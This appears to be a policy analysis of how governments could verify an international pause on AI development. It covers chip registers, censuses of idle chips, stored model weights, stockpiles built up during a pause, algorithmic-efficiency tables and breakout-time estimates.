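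Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, now mainly of historical interest, was for working chips to occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would compare these copies with the training runs the chips' owner had reported. A chip that is off saves nothing, so Shavit also wanted to monitor the supply of chips to prevent anyone from building up an untracked stock.

Aarne and Petrie study a device that would sit beside an AI chip and enforce or confirm rules about its use. The device would not cover the millions of chips made without it, so they want those chips registered to prevent stockpiling. They point out that stockpiles matter only if the agreement is meant to bind everyone, and not if two countries just want assurance about a particular data centre.

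A register of transfers is the cheapest of these options but the weakest for idle assets, because a chip bought before the register began could sit in a warehouse for years without appearing in it. The domestic rules in Plan A would cover more. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post defending the rules, chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register and accept inspections, and resale would need permission. A chip would therefore have a registered owner even before it was installed.

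It is uncertain how long a census would take. The treaty text in the MIRI draft allows 120 days for everything above 16 H100e. Its appendix gives a longer timetable, in which inspectors would find clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest would take two years. The appendix's timetable seems more realistic, though even that assumes governments have prepared well in advance. Power records and satellite images help most with the largest running sites. For chips that are off, inspectors would have to rely mainly on sales records, declarations and visits.

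### Models that already exist

The draft covers stored models in much less detail, with a register of chips but none of weights. By its count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by the middle of 2025, and many of these have open weights. Since nobody can recall those copies, the draft lets people keep using existing models but limits how much further anyone may train them.

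That limit would affect a stored base model more than a finished one. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took about 101,000 chip-hours, or roughly 10²³ operations at 30 percent of an H100's 16-bit speed, so it would have been right at the limit. Beam's reinforcement learning would come to about 5 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 percent utilisation, 500 times the limit, and would still be more than 100 times the limit at 10 percent. A member that kept to the agreement could do very little with a base model like GPT-6.1 Astra's, but one that broke the agreement would save months of work by starting from it.

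A finished model needs no further training, and the limit on chips doesn't prevent anyone from running it. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example fitted on 16 chips with 80 gigabytes each, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. The draft allows this because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running.

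That judgement is now much harder to defend. In November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "High" rating for AI self-improvement. The draft itself warns that once a model can do much of the work of AI development, limits on training are no longer enough and governments also have to control how people run the model. An agreement signed today would therefore need a list of the strongest stored models, including those no customer has used, with the location of each known copy. Nobody could prove the list was complete, but the agreement could require members to declare the models they hold and protect them against theft.

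Scher and colleagues also want the technical body to track new prompting methods, so it would have to retest the listed models from time to time.

### The same chips can do more each year

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed stock of chips becomes more capable over time. Both MIRI documents assume that the computation needed falls about threefold a year. Both take that figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), so they are not independent. That study found that the computation needed halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year.

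The study covers models from 2012 to 2023, before reinforcement learning took up much of the training computation, so today's rate could well be outside that range. Progress is also uneven. By the study's estimate, a single invention, the transformer design that most language models use, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, which equals around two years of progress at the average rate.

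| After three years | Slow (1.8-fold a year) | Middle (threefold) | Fast (5.3-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²³ |
| One idle chip is worth | 6 of today's | 27 of today's | 149 of today's |

Chip failures would hardly offset this. Meta's failure rate implies that more than a quarter of the chips would fail over three years without repairs. At the middle rate, the remaining chips would still do the work of about 19 times the original stock.

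A treaty with fixed limits would therefore become looser every year. To keep unmonitored clusters from becoming more dangerous at the middle rate, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 H100e to about 5 after one year and to less than 1 after three. They would then be counting single chips, and soon home computers. The MIRI authors think it is unclear whether anyone could monitor home computers and that it would be wrong to try.

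This is their main reason for banning research on more efficient training. The ban is the most intrusive part of the draft and probably the hardest to enforce, though they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Without the ban, governments could still count chips accurately, but each year the count would be a poorer measure of what the chips could do.

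### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Factories could keep making chips after training stops. The draft permits members to keep running existing models, so they would have reason to keep buying chips. If the agreement ended or collapsed, each developer could put several years' worth of new chips into its first large training run and use every algorithmic improvement made in the meantime. Progress that would have taken years could then come in one step, leaving little time to test the results.

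The size of the step depends on what the pause covers. Suppose the pause lasts three years and the largest training run afterwards uses the same share of the world's chips as before.

| Effective computation in the first run, compared with the last one before the pause | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve at half that pace | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock doubles every year | 216 times | 42 times | 8 times |
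| Chip stock stays level | 27 times | 5 times | The same |

Half the pace here means a 1.7-fold improvement a year, or a factor of 5 over three years. A pause that stopped only large training runs would be in the top left corner, where the jump is biggest. If the world's stock of compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, the jump would be even larger.

The simplest objection is that a pause doesn't create any of these chips or ideas. Without a pause, developers would have used them as they became available, and would probably have built more capable AI by the end of the three years because each model would have helped them build the next. That is right, but it doesn't answer the concern about the size of the step in capability once the pause ends. Without a pause, people would have seen several intermediate models and had a chance to learn from their faults.

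Companies would probably also buy chips more slowly if they could not use them for training. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, and demand for that half would shrink. But demand for compute to run models has been growing so quickly that it could make up for the drop within a year or two.

The best reply is that an agreement can prevent the accumulation directly. The MIRI draft lets the United States and China jointly cap the yearly production of AI chips, allowing for replacements and modest growth but not for stockpiles. The draft gives no number or unit for the cap. If the cap counted chips, owners could replace every worn-out H100 with one GB300, which would raise the total in H100e 2.5-fold without adding any chips. A cap should therefore be in H100e, perhaps with a second limit on memory.

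Governments could also raise the training limit in stages when they end a pause, so that nobody could jump straight to the largest possible run. This would work if the pause ended by agreement, but if one member ended it by withdrawing, the others would have to consider the full stock from that day.

The draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, within that time, to give up its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. A state leaving to build superintelligence would have good reason to refuse, and the authors themselves cite North Korea's departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They list stronger options, including switches that would let each side shut down the other's chips, and licences that several governments must renew for a chip to keep working. Both of these would disable chips but leave the model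 weights intact.

### Nobody has a sound breakout estimate

Analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time because they knew how much uranium a bomb requires. No comparable figure exists for a dangerous AI model, and none of the estimates in the MIRI draft provides one.

The draft gives several lengths of time that could be mistaken for breakout estimates. According to an appendix, 10,000 H100e would take 1.2 days to do 10²⁴ operations, but this is only the time needed to cross a legal limit, which the draft sets below the level its authors expect to be dangerous. They also think a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That estimate measures how far behind the followers are, and is little help in predicting how soon a member of an agreement could build something dangerous.

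They come closest when they consider destroying all AI chips along with the means to make them. They say a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They say only that a country might be able to move quickly if the chips survive. They give no calculation for either judgement.

A calculation is easy enough, but the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed target. These are the times for 100,000 H100e at 40 percent utilisation, once they are running:

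| Computation needed with today's methods | Today | After three years, slow progress | After three years, middle rate | After three years, fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 14 days | 2.5 days | 13 hours | 2 hours |
| 10²⁷ operations | 145 days | 25 days | 5 days | 1 day |
| 10²⁸ operations | 4 years | 8 months | 54 days | 10 days |

Any breakout time from two hours to four years is defensible here, not counting the time needed to restore idle chips, prepare the data and recover from failed attempts. An actor that already has a suitable model might need no training, so its breakout time could be only hours or days.

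Until we know how much computation a dangerous model requires, it would be more honest to report the time needed to perform a stated number of operations, without calling it breakout time. That figure is still useful for comparing rules. Halving the number of chips a member can restart doubles the training time for every target in the table, and confirming that nobody has a particular stored model may lengthen it by much more.

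### What the pauses of 2026 leave out

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 stopped certain activities but did not limit the company's chips or weights. That was reasonable because the company was repairing its own safeguards, could restart once it was satisfied with the repairs, and did not have to show a rival what it still possessed. A pause between governments could not work the same way. If China announced that it had stopped a training run, the United States would want to know what had happened to the chips and the last checkpoint.

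Recent policy proposals address verification, but mostly for hardware in use. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says governments would need to know where AI chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It separately recommends that US officials track chip sales and develop security guidelines for model weights.

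A first exchange of information could be modest. The MIRI draft describes an early stage in which the two countries would tell each other annually where their data centres are, how large they are and what their most consequential AI systems can do, without sharing any weights. This exchange would be much more useful for judging how fast either side could resume if it also covered the number of chips outside data centres and each side's strongest unreleased models.
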